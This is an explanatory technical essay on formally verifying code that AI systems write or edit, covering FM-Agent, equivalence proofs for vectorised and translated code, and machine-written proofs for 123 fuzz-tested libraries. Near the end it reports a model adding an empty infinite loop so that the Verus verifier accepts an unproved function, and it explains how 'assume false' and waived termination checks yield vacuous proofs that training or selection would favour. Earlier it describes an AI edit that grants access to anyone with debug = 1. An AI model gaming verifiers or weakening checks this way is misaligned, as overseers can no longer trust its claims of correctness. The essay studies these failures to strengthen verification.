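The developers had already tested this code, some of them thoroughly. VibeTensor had 411 test cases, comparisons with the established library PyTorch, and a review by several AI agents.

The bugs vary in seriousness. In the C compiler, 111 made it generate wrong intermediate code, 14 made it crash or hang, and 9 involved optimisations, including failures to remove unnecessary instructions. In VibeTensor, 50 produced wrong results without any warning. In VibeOS, a function that tests a network connection always fails immediately if the time limit is below 10 milliseconds, because it calculates the number of loop passes by integer division, which rounds down to zero.

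The whole analysis took about two days and used 3.4 billion tokens, or roughly 400,000 per function. FM-Agent can work on many functions at once because each has its own specification.

Ding and colleagues also ran a reduced version of their method on the C compiler. It found 57 bugs, while the full method found 339. The reduced version derives specifications from each function's own code instead of from its callers, and it asks the model directly whether the code meets the specification instead of reasoning forwards. Because both changes were made together, the comparison can't show which one accounts for more of the missed bugs. The `nullptr` bug suggests that specifications matter a great deal, since even good reasoning would not have found it from the wrong specification. Separating the two effects would require a version with caller-based specifications and no forward reasoning.

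### Checking again after an edit

Repeating an analysis of this size after every change would be too expensive, so FM-Agent can reuse its earlier results. It checks a function again in three cases:

- Somebody has changed or added the function.
- The function's specification has changed.
- The function calls another function whose specification has changed.

The last case follows from ordinary Hoare logic. The argument that a caller is correct relies only on the specification of the function it calls, so the argument remains valid as long as that specification does.

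FM-Agent also uses a description of what the change was for, because looking only at the edited code would miss places that somebody should have edited but didn't. The description can come from the developer, the commit message or the prompt given to the AI system. A language model uses it to choose the modules and then the files that seem relevant, and FM-Agent ranks the functions inside them. The model then decides whether each top-ranked function's specification needs updating.

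Letting the model update the specification has a risk that keeping it fixed doesn't. In the permission check example, an AI system was asked to make testing easier and edited the check so that anyone with debug = 1 gets access. FM-Agent would show the model the old specification, the new code and the request. The edit will pass if the model concludes that the developer wanted the debug exception and adds it to the specification, and fail if the model keeps "only administrators get access". The outcome then depends on how the model interprets the same vague request that led to the edit. Ding and colleagues' evaluation does not test this mode.

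### Why neither method is sound

A *sound* verifier never approves a program that violates its specification. For forward reasoning to be sound, the description at each step must include every state the program can reach. If it omits one, the final check can succeed even if that state violates the requirement. Including extra states keeps the reasoning sound, though it may cause false alarms.

The rules of the calculus guarantee that no state is missing, but a language model can overlook a case at any step, and every later step then starts from the incomplete description. The model can also merge two branches badly or misjudge whether the final description meets the requirement.

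Bouras and colleagues write that HoarePrompt "does not guarantee correctness", but they hope its informal arguments can be a first step towards formal proofs. Ding and colleagues write that FM-Agent cannot ensure soundness and that they don't intend it to replace formal verifiers. Its advantage is scale, since they know of no automated verifier that can handle all four of their systems. FM-Agent's documentation warns that weaker models may reach incorrect conclusions.

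In *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, Li and Song (2026) had models write English specifications and check C programs against them for memory errors and integer overflow. These checks don't depend on what the developer intended, so the right answers were known in advance. In 2,786 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 4 bugs and raised 354 false alarms, while GPT-5.4 missed 165 and raised 230. CPAchecker, a conventional verifier, made no mistakes but gave no answer in 247 cases. (One sentence in the paper swaps the definitions of the two error counts, but its discussion and scoring use them as here.) Li and Song conclude that language models can't yet serve as sound verifiers on their own.

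*Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the caller-based specifications but uses a solver for the checking. One of its examples is a function adapted from VibeOS that reads four bytes from memory. The model first proposed the precondition that the address isn't null. The checker found a case where fewer than four bytes were available, so the model strengthened the precondition to require four readable bytes, and the checker then proved the function safe. Any caller now has to meet that precondition. The checker unrolls loops only a limited number of times, so its proofs don't rule out bugs in longer runs.

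### Confirmed bugs don't need a sound method

If a test demonstrates a bug, it doesn't matter how somebody found it. Anyone can give the C compiler a program containing `nullptr`, and the result doesn't depend on the quality of the English reasoning that suggested the test. O'Hearn intended incorrectness logic for the same purpose, to show that a bug exists, and one reachable bad state is enough for that. FM-Agent tries up to ten tests for each suspected bug and reports the bug only if a test confirms it.

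How reliable a confirmation is depends on how FM-Agent decides that an output is wrong. Crashes are obvious, and it could compare the C compiler's results with those of GCC, an established compiler, and the database engine's with DuckDB's. When there is nothing to compare against, it uses the results that its own specifications predict. If a model has written the wrong specification, the test may then confirm a bug that doesn't exist.

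Soundness does matter for functions in which FM-Agent reports no bugs. Such a function may be correct, the model may have missed a bug, or all ten tests may have failed to trigger a real bug. Ding and colleagues do not estimate how many bugs FM-Agent missed or report how many suspected bugs the tests failed to confirm.

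## Code that an AI system has modified

FM-Agent has to infer specifications because nobody has written any. But when an AI system edits working code to make it faster or tidier, or translates it into another language, the old version can serve as the specification. *Equivalence checking* means proving that the two versions, started in equal states, end in equal states. Only the results visible to the rest of the program have to be equal, so the new version may use different helper variables.

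If the code has no loops, we can calculate the strongest postconditions of the original and modified versions and compare them, as with AlphaDev's shortened sorting routine. Loops still need an invariant, but it only has to relate the two versions, which is often much easier than describing what either one calculates.

### Eight elements at a time

This loop adds up the n elements of an array a:

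`s := 0; i := 0; while i < n do (s := s + a[i]; i := i + 1)`

Many processors can add several numbers with one instruction. An AI system that has to speed up the loop might therefore *vectorise* it, taking the elements in blocks of eight and then handling the remainder one by one:

`t := 0; j := 0;`

`while j + 8 ≤ n do (t := t + a[j] + a[j+1] + … + a[j+7]; j := j + 8);`

`while j < n do (t := t + a[j]; j := j + 1)`

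To prove s = t, we could treat the old version followed by the new one as a single program. But we would then have to establish between the two versions that s is the sum of all n elements, just as we needed r1 = x·y between the loops of the program that multiplied x by y twice.

We can avoid this by running the two versions in step, with eight passes of the old loop for each block. The invariant is then "same sum, same position", or s = t and i = j. It holds throughout:

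- **Entry:** all four variables are 0.
- **Each block:** if j + 8 ≤ n and i = j, the old loop is sure to make eight more passes. They add a[i] to a[i+7] to s and 8 to i. The new loop adds the same eight elements to t and 8 to j.
- **Remainder:** both versions now take one element per pass, with the same test and the same body.
- **Exit:** since i = j, both loops stop together, with s = t.

Each step compares two loop-free pieces of code, so the calculation is mechanical. The proof doesn't require a formula for the sum, and it would be the same if both versions added f(a[i]) instead of a[i], even if nobody understood f.

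Such invariants are called *relational*, and they can be very simple. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (2026) describes a compiler, built with Claude Code, that produces a certificate for each optimisation. Every relational invariant in its current certificates equates a variable in the new program with a variable or a constant in the old one.

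Vectorised code often keeps eight running totals and adds them together at the end. The link between the two versions is then s = t0 + t1 + … + t7. This holds for integers, even if they wrap round, but fails for floating-point numbers, because adding them in a different order can change the rounding. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ is 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. The versions are therefore not equivalent for floating-point numbers, and somebody has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

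### Why seven elements are too few

Suppose the AI system's block loop adds a[j+6] twice instead of adding a[j+6] and a[j+7]. With seven elements or fewer, the test j + 8 ≤ n is false at the start, so the block loop never runs. The remainder loop, which is a copy of the old loop, adds all the elements. A check that unrolls the loops only far enough for seven elements therefore compares the old loop with its copy and misses any bug inside the block loop.

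An array of eight elements is enough to expose this bug. If the first seven are 0 and the last is 1, the old version returns 1 and the new one returns 0. If the mistake were instead to leave out "t +", each block would overwrite the total rather than add to it. The total would still be right after the first block, because t was 0, and the remainder loop would add the rest correctly. The result would therefore be right for every array of up to 15 elements and could be wrong only for arrays of 16 or more.

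The relational invariant exposes both bugs without requiring a choice of array length. In the case of the second bug, if a block starts with s = t = 5 and its eight elements are all 0, the old version keeps 5 and the new one gets 0, so the invariant fails.

The first experiments of this kind used bounded checks. *LLM-Vectorizer* (Taneja, Laird and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 vectorise 149 loops and compared each result with the original using Alive2, a tool that translates two pieces of compiled code into a formula for an SMT solver. The check unrolled the old loop eight times and the new loop once, and assumed that no elements were left over. It enters the block loop but covers only one block, so it would miss the bug that overwrites the total. Even so, adding it to testing raised the number of rewrites refuted from 24 to 61. *VecTrans* (2025) also follows unit tests with Alive2, but first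 checks that the tests reject a deliberately wrong version of the function.

### Translations from C to Rust

Recent systems have language models write proofs that cover any number of passes through a loop. In *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) had GPT-6 Sol translate 519 C programs into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. GPT-6.1 Sol then tried to prove each translation correct in the proof assistant Rocq. In one example, the C program sorts a list and uses an index to look for equal neighbours, while the Rust version slides a two-element window along the list. The main part of the loop invariant is that when the C index is i, the window starts at i − 1.

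The system proved 486 of the translations correct, at an average of 24 minutes and $3.05 each. It reported differences in 26, but only 3 of these were real translation errors. It failed on 7 that used features it didn't support.

One of the three errors appears only on enormous inputs. The C program stores a string's length as a 32-bit number, so it processes only three characters of a string that has 2³² + 3. The Rust version truncates the length in the same way when it creates its array, but then goes through the whole string and crashes. Unrolling the loop a practical number of times would not reach this case. Two earlier tools, VERT and RustAssure, gave no valid counterexample for any of the three errors. VERT unrolls loops at most 14 times. On the same 519 translations, it approved 158, reported differences in 132 and gave no result for 229.

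Tests would be unlikely to find the string error either. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) describes a checker for refactored Python code that runs both versions on generated inputs, 2,000 for a single function, and rejects the new version at the first difference. It would probably catch both array bugs, since arrays of 16 elements are easy to generate, but it would be unlikely to generate the strings of four billion characters needed to expose the string error.

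Most of the 23 false alarms came from C's rules on overflow. The C standard allows a program to do anything when a signed integer overflows, so the Rust version cannot be wrong in that case. But Kim and colleagues compare the compiled programs, and by then the compiler has chosen a particular behaviour for the C version. Because C leaves some behaviour open, they prove *refinement* rather than equivalence, which means that the new program can do only what the old one could have done.

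### Optimised code

In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol to speed up 189 Lean functions and prove that each new version returns the same result as the old one for every valid input. It succeeded for 156. The median speedup over all 189 was only 12%, but some speedups were far larger.

The three largest speedups, up to 128,292 times, came from replacing a loop that adds numbers with a formula similar to n(n + 1)/2. The new version has no loop to run in step with the old one, so the proof needs the formula for the sum. In another function, the old code explored every subsequence of a list to find the longest increasing one, and the new code filled in a table. To connect the two versions, the model had to prove that each table lookup returns the same value as the old recursive function, for every remaining part of the list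 and every possible previous element.

Ye and colleagues also optimised 17 applications, using 92 proved rewrites. Agents had translated these applications from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean, and the team tested the translations but did not prove them correct. The proofs therefore cover only the changes from the first Lean versions to the optimised ones. The optimised applications were 12% faster than the first Lean versions on average, but still about seven times slower than the originals.

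Compilers make similar rewrites by fixed rules. In *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model try to prove whether each of 148 such rewrites was correct. Half were wrong. The model succeeded on 147, including 27 of the 28 with loops, though those with loops came from a restricted class.

*Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) translated eBPF programs, which run inside the Linux kernel, from C to Rust and used a solver to compare the two versions. The kernel accepts only programs with bounded running time, so none of them had unbounded loops.

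| Experiment | Changes | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taneja and colleagues, 2024 | 149 loops vectorised | 57 | 61 | 31 | bounded check |
| Dasu and colleagues, 2026 | 115 C programs translated | 109 | none in the final versions | 3, and 3 more proved in part | bounded by the kernel |
| Liao and colleagues, 2026 | 148 compiler rewrites, not by AI | 74 | 73 | 1 | any number of passes |
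| Ye and colleagues, 2026 | 189 functions optimised | 156 | not reported | 33 with no faster proved version | any number of passes |
| Kim and colleagues, 2026 | 519 C programs translated | 486 | 3, and 23 false alarms | 7 | any number of passes |

These rates come from different tasks, and most of the programs are small. The programs that Kim and colleagues used average 13 lines. Their slowest proof, for a program with three nested loops, took more than five hours.

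### Right answers with wrong reasons

Finding the relational invariant can be hard even when the programs are short. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) gives an example from a program that draws the Mandelbrot set, a fractal. For each pixel, the program repeatedly updates two numbers, x and y, starting from 0. The old version resets them at the end of each pixel, and the optimised version does so at the start of the next.

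Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged the two versions equivalent, but its explanation claimed that x and y have the same values in both versions each time they reach the outer loop's test. In one run, x is 0 at that point in the old version and 5 in the new one, while y is 0 in both. The correct invariant has three cases: before the first pixel, between pixels, and after the last pixel. Opus found this invariant when it had to write a machine-checkable proof.

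Wang and colleagues tested five models on 200 pairs of equivalent programs. The models judged 90.6% of the pairs correctly, although answering "equivalent" every time would have scored 100%. Their proofs passed the checks in 56.4% of cases on the first attempt and 79.7% after feedback. GPT-6.1 Sol's proofs passed in 94% of cases on the first attempt.

Some of these proofs establish less than others because a model could leave a claim unproved for a solver to check, and the solver unrolled loops only to a fixed limit. Such claims covered 16% of the program statements in GPT-6.1 Sol's accepted first attempts and 94% in GPT-6 Luna's, so most of Luna's accepted proofs amount to bounded checks.

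### Old bugs and intended changes

If new code is proved equivalent to the old version, it also has the old version's bugs. `filetop`, one of the programs that Dasu and colleagues translated, copied 4,096 bytes for every file name, however short. The extra bytes came from neighbouring kernel memory and exposed addresses that help attackers. A faithful translation would leak the same data. The usual way of reading a name in Rust stops at the end of the name, which fixes the bug but makes the equivalence check fail.

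A failed check can therefore mean that the new version is wrong or that the old one was. The solver can't decide which, because that requires a judgement about what the program should do. Dasu and colleagues have a language model decide instead, and it identified nine old bugs, eight of which the developers have since fixed.

The same problem arises whenever an edit is meant to change behaviour. An equivalence checker would reject the edited permission check whether or not the owner had asked for the debug exception, so it would need information about the edit's purpose, as FM-Agent does.

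We can still prove a weaker claim, that the two permission checks agree whenever debug ≠ 1, which confirms that the edit changed nothing else. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) uses *conditional equivalence*, which requires agreement only where the old version already behaved acceptably. It also compares only the results that callers use. In its example, a function should reduce both the width and the height of a box, but the old version reduces only the width. The repair is safe for a caller that reads only the width, because that caller gets the same answer before and after.

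The tool reached a verdict on only 70 of 272 pairs of C programs from a public benchmark. Adding specifications that language models proposed raised this number to between 102 and 106, but most of the extra verdicts were false alarms. The tool never approved a pair that was not equivalent under its own definition.

### Repairing Dafny programs

To repair a bug, we need a specification that doesn't come from the faulty code. Wu, Mendes and Abreu (2025), in *Specification-Guided Repair of Arithmetic Errors in Dafny Programs using LLMs*, used the specifications in Dafny programs, first to locate a fault and then to check the repair. One example should return the absolute value of x:

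`if x ≥ 0 then res := x else res := x * 1`

The tool works forwards through each branch, as in the strongest postcondition calculus. At the end of the second branch, it has derived "x < 0 and res = x * 1". The specification requires res = −x when x is negative, which doesn't follow from this, so the tool marks the assignment to res as suspicious. A language model then receives the program with that line marked and suggests `res := −x`, and Dafny verifies the result. The model gets up to three attempts for each suspicious line.

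To test this, Wu and colleagues made 3,104 faulty versions of verified programs, each with one arithmetic error, such as + changed to −. The tool marked the faulty line as suspicious in 89.7% of them. But it marked about half of all lines in one group of programs and about 70% in the other, so a random choice of that many lines would often have included the faulty one.

Sometimes the specification doesn't determine which line is wrong. If `s := 1 + 2; s := s + 1` should produce 3, the error may be in either statement. Wu and colleagues had changed the first statement, but their tool flagged the second, where the wrong total appears, and changing that statement to `s := s` also gives 3.

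GPT-4o mini repaired 74.18% of the programs. Llama 3 and Mistral 7B each repaired less than half, and Llemma 7B, a model trained for mathematics, repaired less than 5%. All four models are now old. The method of locating faults covers only partial correctness, so it can miss an error that makes a loop run forever. Wu and colleagues also assumed that every specification was right and that every program had exactly one fault, but the owner of a real program cannot assume either.

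## Machine-written proofs for 123 software libraries

A Dafny program can be repaired because it comes with a specification. Most real software has none, but many open-source libraries have *fuzz tests*, which run the code on random data to find crashes. Every fuzz test implies the simple specification that the code should handle any data. In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published a project in which Claude used these tests to prove security properties of 123 libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the result as evidence that verifying existing software no longer takes years of expert effort. The proofs are about compiled code, the instructions a processor runs.

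### From a fuzz test to a theorem

A fuzz test needs an entry point, a short function that takes an array of bytes and passes it to the library. A program called a fuzzer calls this function repeatedly with random or slightly altered inputs. The 123 libraries come from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which runs such tests on open-source software continuously.

A fuzzer tries only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, however long it runs. The number of different byte arrays shorter than 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. If a parser crashes only when four bytes of a file match a checksum of the rest, a random file has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of crashing it.

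The project replaced "no input tried so far" with "no input". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a procedure that we can break into four steps:

1. Compile the entry point and the library into one program for RISC-V, a family of processors with a relatively simple instruction set.
2. State the expected outcome of the fuzz test as a theorem about the compiled program.
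3. Have Claude write a proof of the theorem for the proof assistant Rocq.
4. Have Rocq's kernel, the small part that makes the final check, accept or reject the proof.

When Claude found a bug along the way, it also patched the code.

For a small example, suppose a library function looks for the zero byte that marks the end of a name. The input is an array d of n bytes:

`i := 0; while d[i] ≠ 0 do i := i + 1`

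If the input has no zero byte, the loop goes on to read d[n], which lies past the end of the array. The rules used so far assumed that evaluating an expression can't crash, so they need a small extension. We can treat a bad read as a run that ends in a special "crashed" state, which no acceptable postcondition includes. The weakest precondition (wp) of `y := d[i]` is then

0 ≤ i < n and Q[y := d[i]].

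The weakest precondition for the whole loop to exit normally is "at least one byte of d is 0". The theorem requires a normal exit for every input, so an input of a single byte with the value 65 is a counterexample. The theorem can't be proved until somebody changes the loop's test to `i < n and d[i] ≠ 0`, which reads d[i] only if i is in range.

### What each theorem says

According to EconoTimes, the proofs address whether the compiled program C exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, for any input under 64 MB. We can write this as "P implies wp(C, Q)", where P limits the input size and Q is the set of normal exit states.

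Under that wording, the theorems cover termination, because a program that hangs never exits. But OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says only that no failures occur for inputs of up to 64 MB. A program that loops forever without touching forbidden memory would satisfy this weaker claim. The difference matters for security because an attacker could disable a server with one malformed file that makes it hang. Even the stronger claim doesn't limit running time, so a program that took a year to process an input would still satisfy it.

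Memory errors need a careful definition at this level. A processor has no record of where one array ends and the next begins, so it will write past the end of an array if the program owns the memory there. The program then continues with damaged data and may still exit normally. To exclude such errors, a theorem must either specify which addresses each part of the program may use or apply to a program with checks compiled into it.

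Assertions in a fuzz test can make the theorem much stronger than "no crash". For example, fuzz tests sometimes compress the input, decompress it and assert that the result matches the original. A proof that this assertion never fails establishes something about what the library computes, although a compressor that returns its input unchanged could also pass. Without assertions, the theorem doesn't constrain the output, so an image decoder that turns every picture black would pass.

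The theorem also covers only what the entry point calls. The 123 libraries have 239 proved entry points, or about two each. A library function that none of these entry points reaches could contain any bug.

### Loops and the 64 MB limit

The size limit bounds any loop over the input. A loop that takes one byte per pass makes at most about 64 million passes, so in principle we could unroll it. Neither EconoTimes nor OpenNET describes how the proofs handle loops, but OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program with 18,000 instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. That is far too short to deal with each pass separately, so the proofs almost certainly use invariants or an equivalent form of induction.

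The repaired search function needs only a simple invariant, 0 ≤ i ≤ n. It holds when the loop starts and after every pass, because the body runs only if i < n. Every read therefore falls inside the array. As in the adding loop, n − i serves as the termination measure. The invariant doesn't mention what the function is looking for. Invariants for crash-freedom often consist of index ranges and facts about which memory is in use, and they are easier to find than an equation such as s = i(i + 1)/2. They can still be hard to find. A decompressor, for example, may copy from a position calculated from earlier bytes, and the proof must then establish which positions those bytes allow.

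This proof works for any n as long as i is an unlimited integer. If i is a signed 32-bit number, it wraps round to a negative value after about two billion passes, and the function then reads memory before the start of the array if the array is long enough and has no zero byte. Inputs under 64 MB are too short to cause this, so a theorem limited to them would be true of the faulty function. Such a theorem would also miss the mistake that Kim and colleagues found in a translation from C to Rust, which requires a string more than 60 times as long as the limit.

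EconoTimes reports that the project modelled each program with a fixed memory budget, so the proofs could only cover files up to some size. This limit doesn't matter for software that rejects larger files anyway, but the guarantee doesn't apply when a library is given a video of several gigabytes.

The calculation could run forward or backward through the code. Each machine instruction amounts to an assignment to a register or to memory, plus an update of the *program counter*, the register that holds the address of the next instruction. A loop in compiled code is a jump back to an earlier address. Floyd's method for flowcharts suits compiled code better than Hoare's rule for `while`, because it requires an invariant at one point in each cycle of jumps but no loop syntax. The published accounts do not identify the direction Claude used, and Rocq's kernel would accept a correct proof of either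 kind.

### How many lines, and how many bugs

The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET and Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, instead writes of "a billion lines of Rocq" and links to Anthropic's report without explaining the number.

The figure of 180 million lines fits the other data much better than a billion. At 600,000 lines each, 239 programs would need about 143 million lines. A billion lines would mean more than four million per program. Keles may have been rounding freely, or counting work that didn't end up in the 239 proofs.

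Claude wrote about 900 times as many lines of proof as the team behind the seL4 kernel did in 20 person-years, and according to EconoTimes the work took a few weeks. This comparison overstates Claude's achievement, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification describes, which is much harder than showing that it doesn't crash. Length also doesn't indicate quality. Nobody has to read the proofs, so Claude could use 30 lines where an expert would use three.

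EconoTimes and OpenNET report neither a cost nor the number of entry points Claude attempted. Some attempts failed, since Anthropic is publishing specifications for targets it could not prove. Without knowing how many failed, we can't say whether 239 is most of the attempts or a small part.

The search for proofs also exposed bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including logic errors and buffer overflows. One of the overflows, CVE-2026-56132, was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML. A failed proof attempt is a good way to find such bugs because it stops at a specific instruction with a specific condition unproved. In the search example, the proof stops at the read of d[i] because i < n is unproved, so the obvious next step is to look for an input that makes i equal to n.

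If Claude had to patch a library first, the theorem is about the patched version. Users of the released version get no guarantee until the developers accept the patch and the users install the update. Anthropic's published proofs are for the targets that needed no code changes, so their theorems apply to code people already have.

### What the proofs rest on

A proof about source code holds for the compiled program only if the compiler translates the code correctly. The project's proofs were about the compiled programs themselves, so they didn't depend on the compiler being correct. They also didn't need a formal definition of C, which is notoriously complicated. Each program was *static*, meaning that it contained all the library code it needed, so the proofs also had to cover the standard C library functions it called.

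*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified implementation of the compression format zlib revealed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code on which compiled Lean programs depend. The proof about zlib was correct, but it didn't cover the runtime. A theorem about the complete compiled program would have covered it.

What remains to be trusted is still substantial:

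- **The statement of the theorem**, including the entry point and the definition of a normal exit.
- **The model of the processor**, a formal description of what each RISC-V instruction does.
- **The model of Linux**, which describes how the system responds when the program asks for memory or reads a file.
- **Rocq's kernel.**

Claude is not on the list because a sound kernel rejects wrong proofs. But if the processor model gives the wrong result for one rare instruction, the kernel will still accept every proof that uses that instruction, even though those proofs may be worthless.

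The models also assume a single-threaded program, so the proofs don't cover crashes that occur when two threads change the same data. According to OpenNET, they don't cover hardware faults or dynamic linking either. In dynamic linking, a program loads its libraries when it starts. Most desktop programs do this, and many use several threads.

Another limitation is that the theorem covers only the RISC-V build of each library, and few people run these libraries on RISC-V. Compiling the same C code for another processor produces a different program, which can be unsafe even when the RISC-V program is safe. Suppose a library uses a byte, stored in C's type `char`, to look up an entry in a table of 256. By convention, `char` is unsigned on RISC-V, so the byte 200 selects entry 200. On the x86 processors in most PCs and servers, `char` is signed, so the same byte becomes −56 and the library reads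 memory before the start of the table. Many libraries also contain hand-tuned code for x86 that a RISC-V build leaves out.

Proofs for x86 are coming more slowly. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, calls x86 notably harder to model than RISC-V but far more common in practice. Eight days after Anthropic's report, Leip announced a machine-checked proof about one complete x86 program running as a Linux process. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 believe it is the first such proof published. They too combined AI models with expert guidance.

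### Criticism

Keles is optimistic about formal verification and welcomes proofs about compiled code, but argues that they solve only a small part of the problem. The trusted part is "still huge", since the models of the processor and of Linux both need checking by other means. Keles also objects to the phrase "formally verified software" and thinks we should instead say which properties of which program somebody has verified. Readers could once assume that a verified compiler or kernel had a meaningful specification, because experts had spent years on it and risked their reputations, and other experts had reviewed it, though those systems still had bugs. AI has made proofs so easy to produce that readers can no longer assume this.

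The criticism applies more to headlines about the project than to the project itself. Keles credits the announcement with stating its limitations and what has to be trusted. Anthropic has also released previously unpublished trusted components and invited others to check the work. This is the right response to the complaint about the models, provided that somebody accepts. A reviewer can ignore the 180 million lines and read the theorem statements and the models.

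Tolmach and Klaus (2026) made a related argument in *The proof is in the spec*, three weeks before the project appeared. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services. An Anthropic engineer had asked Claude to formalise a software toolkit in Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus accepted that the bugs were real, but pointed out that a proof about a model of the code doesn't establish whether the code itself is correct. In their view, the hard part is now choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. The Anthropic and Theorem project avoids one of these difficulties because its theorems are about the compiled program itself, so Claude did not have to rewrite the library in Lean first. The project still needed a specification, but made this easier by using a property so basic that almost every program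 should have it.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proved much richer properties of a single library, `libsignal`, which implements the encryption protocol of the messaging app Signal. It verified the library's unmodified machine code. The properties include *forward secrecy*, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages, and *post-compromise security*, which means that the protection recovers after such a theft. No fuzz test contains these properties, so an agent wrote the specifications in Lean with human guidance. Other agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, which a determined group of people could read.

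| Project | Compiled code | Processor | What the proofs establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem, October 2026 | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | RISC-V | no crash, memory error or failed assertion for inputs under 64 MB |
| Zellic and V12, October 2026 | one complete Linux program | x86 | the behaviour of the running process |
| Google DeepMind, November 2026 | Signal's library | AArch64, used in most phones | secrecy and authentication properties of the protocol |

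### Existing libraries and AI-written code

AI wrote the proofs in the main part of the project but not the libraries, which are established open-source projects that OSS-Fuzz was already testing. The method doesn't depend on who wrote the code, because the proof starts from compiled instructions, and these are the same kind for AI-written programs as for any others. A developer could therefore ask for the same theorem about an AI-written file parser. The theorem would be useful because we can say that the parser shouldn't crash without first specifying what it is for.

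The libraries had an advantage that new code often lacks, because somebody had already written fuzz tests for them and chosen which functions to test. If an AI system writes both the program and the entry point, it can easily leave out the function with the bug. Fuzzing had also removed many of the easy bugs, so we don't know how a proof effort would fare on untested code.

Proofs of crash-freedom also rule out only some of the bugs in AI-written code. The permission check never crashes and has no loop, so it would pass a theorem of this kind both before and after the edit that let in any guest with debug = 1. Only a few of the bugs that FM-Agent confirmed in Anthropic's C compiler were crashes or hangs. That compiler is written in Rust, which prevents most memory errors, so crashes would probably make up a larger share of the bugs in a program written in C.

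Two smaller parts of the project went beyond crash-freedom. In one, OpenNET reports, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows RFC 1950, which defines the format. In the other, which did involve AI-written code, Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of Python and proved with the Rust verifier Verus that it behaves like CPython, the standard interpreter.

Python has no official formal definition, so the proof relies on a written description of how CPython behaves. It covers every program in the supported part of Python, but it can't show that the description is accurate. The team tested that by running more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, leaving roughly 850 programs on which they differed, which OpenNET describes as known edge cases. The tests can't rule out differences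 on programs that weren't run.

AI-written code also changes quickly, and a theorem about a compiled program is about that exact sequence of instructions. Editing one line or upgrading the compiler can move code to new addresses and put different values in the registers, and the old proof then no longer applies as it stands. A proof about source code would survive a compiler upgrade, but relying on it for the compiled program requires trusting the compiler. If Claude can repair a 600,000-line proof as easily as it can adapt the code, keeping proofs up to date only takes computing time. The project proved each library once, so it didn't test whether Claude can do this.

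## Proofs that succeed without showing the code is right

The theorems about the 123 libraries are weak, but the people behind the project chose them and published what they state. With other machine-written proofs, nobody notices that the theorem is weak. The verifier correctly accepts these proofs, but they don't show that the code does its job. Verification researchers call such proofs *vacuous*.

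### Programs that never finish

`while true do skip` never finishes, so its strongest postcondition (sp) is "false", whatever the precondition. Since "false" implies every condition, the program passes every partial-correctness check, including those for a sorting routine, a compiler or a permission check. An endless loop has the same effect inside a longer program, because by the rule for sequences the sp is still "false" after every later statement.

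No programmer would submit this program, but an automatic process might select it. Suppose an AI system writes a thousand candidate programs and keeps those that pass verification, or a training process rewards a model whenever the verifier accepts its answer. An endless loop is much easier to write than a working program with all its invariants, so both processes favour it.

*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) shows a Rust function, written by a model, that should return the largest number so far for each position in a list. The code calculated these numbers correctly but lacked the loop invariant that the verifier, Verus, needed to prove this. Just before returning the result, the model had added an empty infinite loop. Verus accepted the function, which would have hung on every input. Verus now requires a termination measure for every loop.

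People also get such proofs by accident. Jessie, a verification tool for C, did not require termination proofs by default. Moy (2008), in *Partial correctness explained to children!*, told a user of the tool that every postcondition is true after an endless loop because no run gets past the loop.

Dafny requires a proof of termination by default, and it rejects `while true do skip` because no measure decreases on each pass. A programmer can waive the requirement by writing `decreases *`, so anyone who selects or trains on Dafny's verdict also has to check for that clause. Because of this requirement, Dafny may also reject a program that does finish. In an example from *VeriEquivBench* (2025), the measure is the number of cells in a grid minus the number of land cells visited so far. Dafny reported that the measure "might not decrease" because the program didn't state the intermediate facts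 needed for the proof.

Termination proofs don't rule out every trick of this kind. Verification languages have a statement `assume B`, which makes the verifier ignore all runs in which B is false. Its sp from P is "P and B", so the sp of `assume false` is "false". A termination check doesn't catch this because `assume false` contains no loop.

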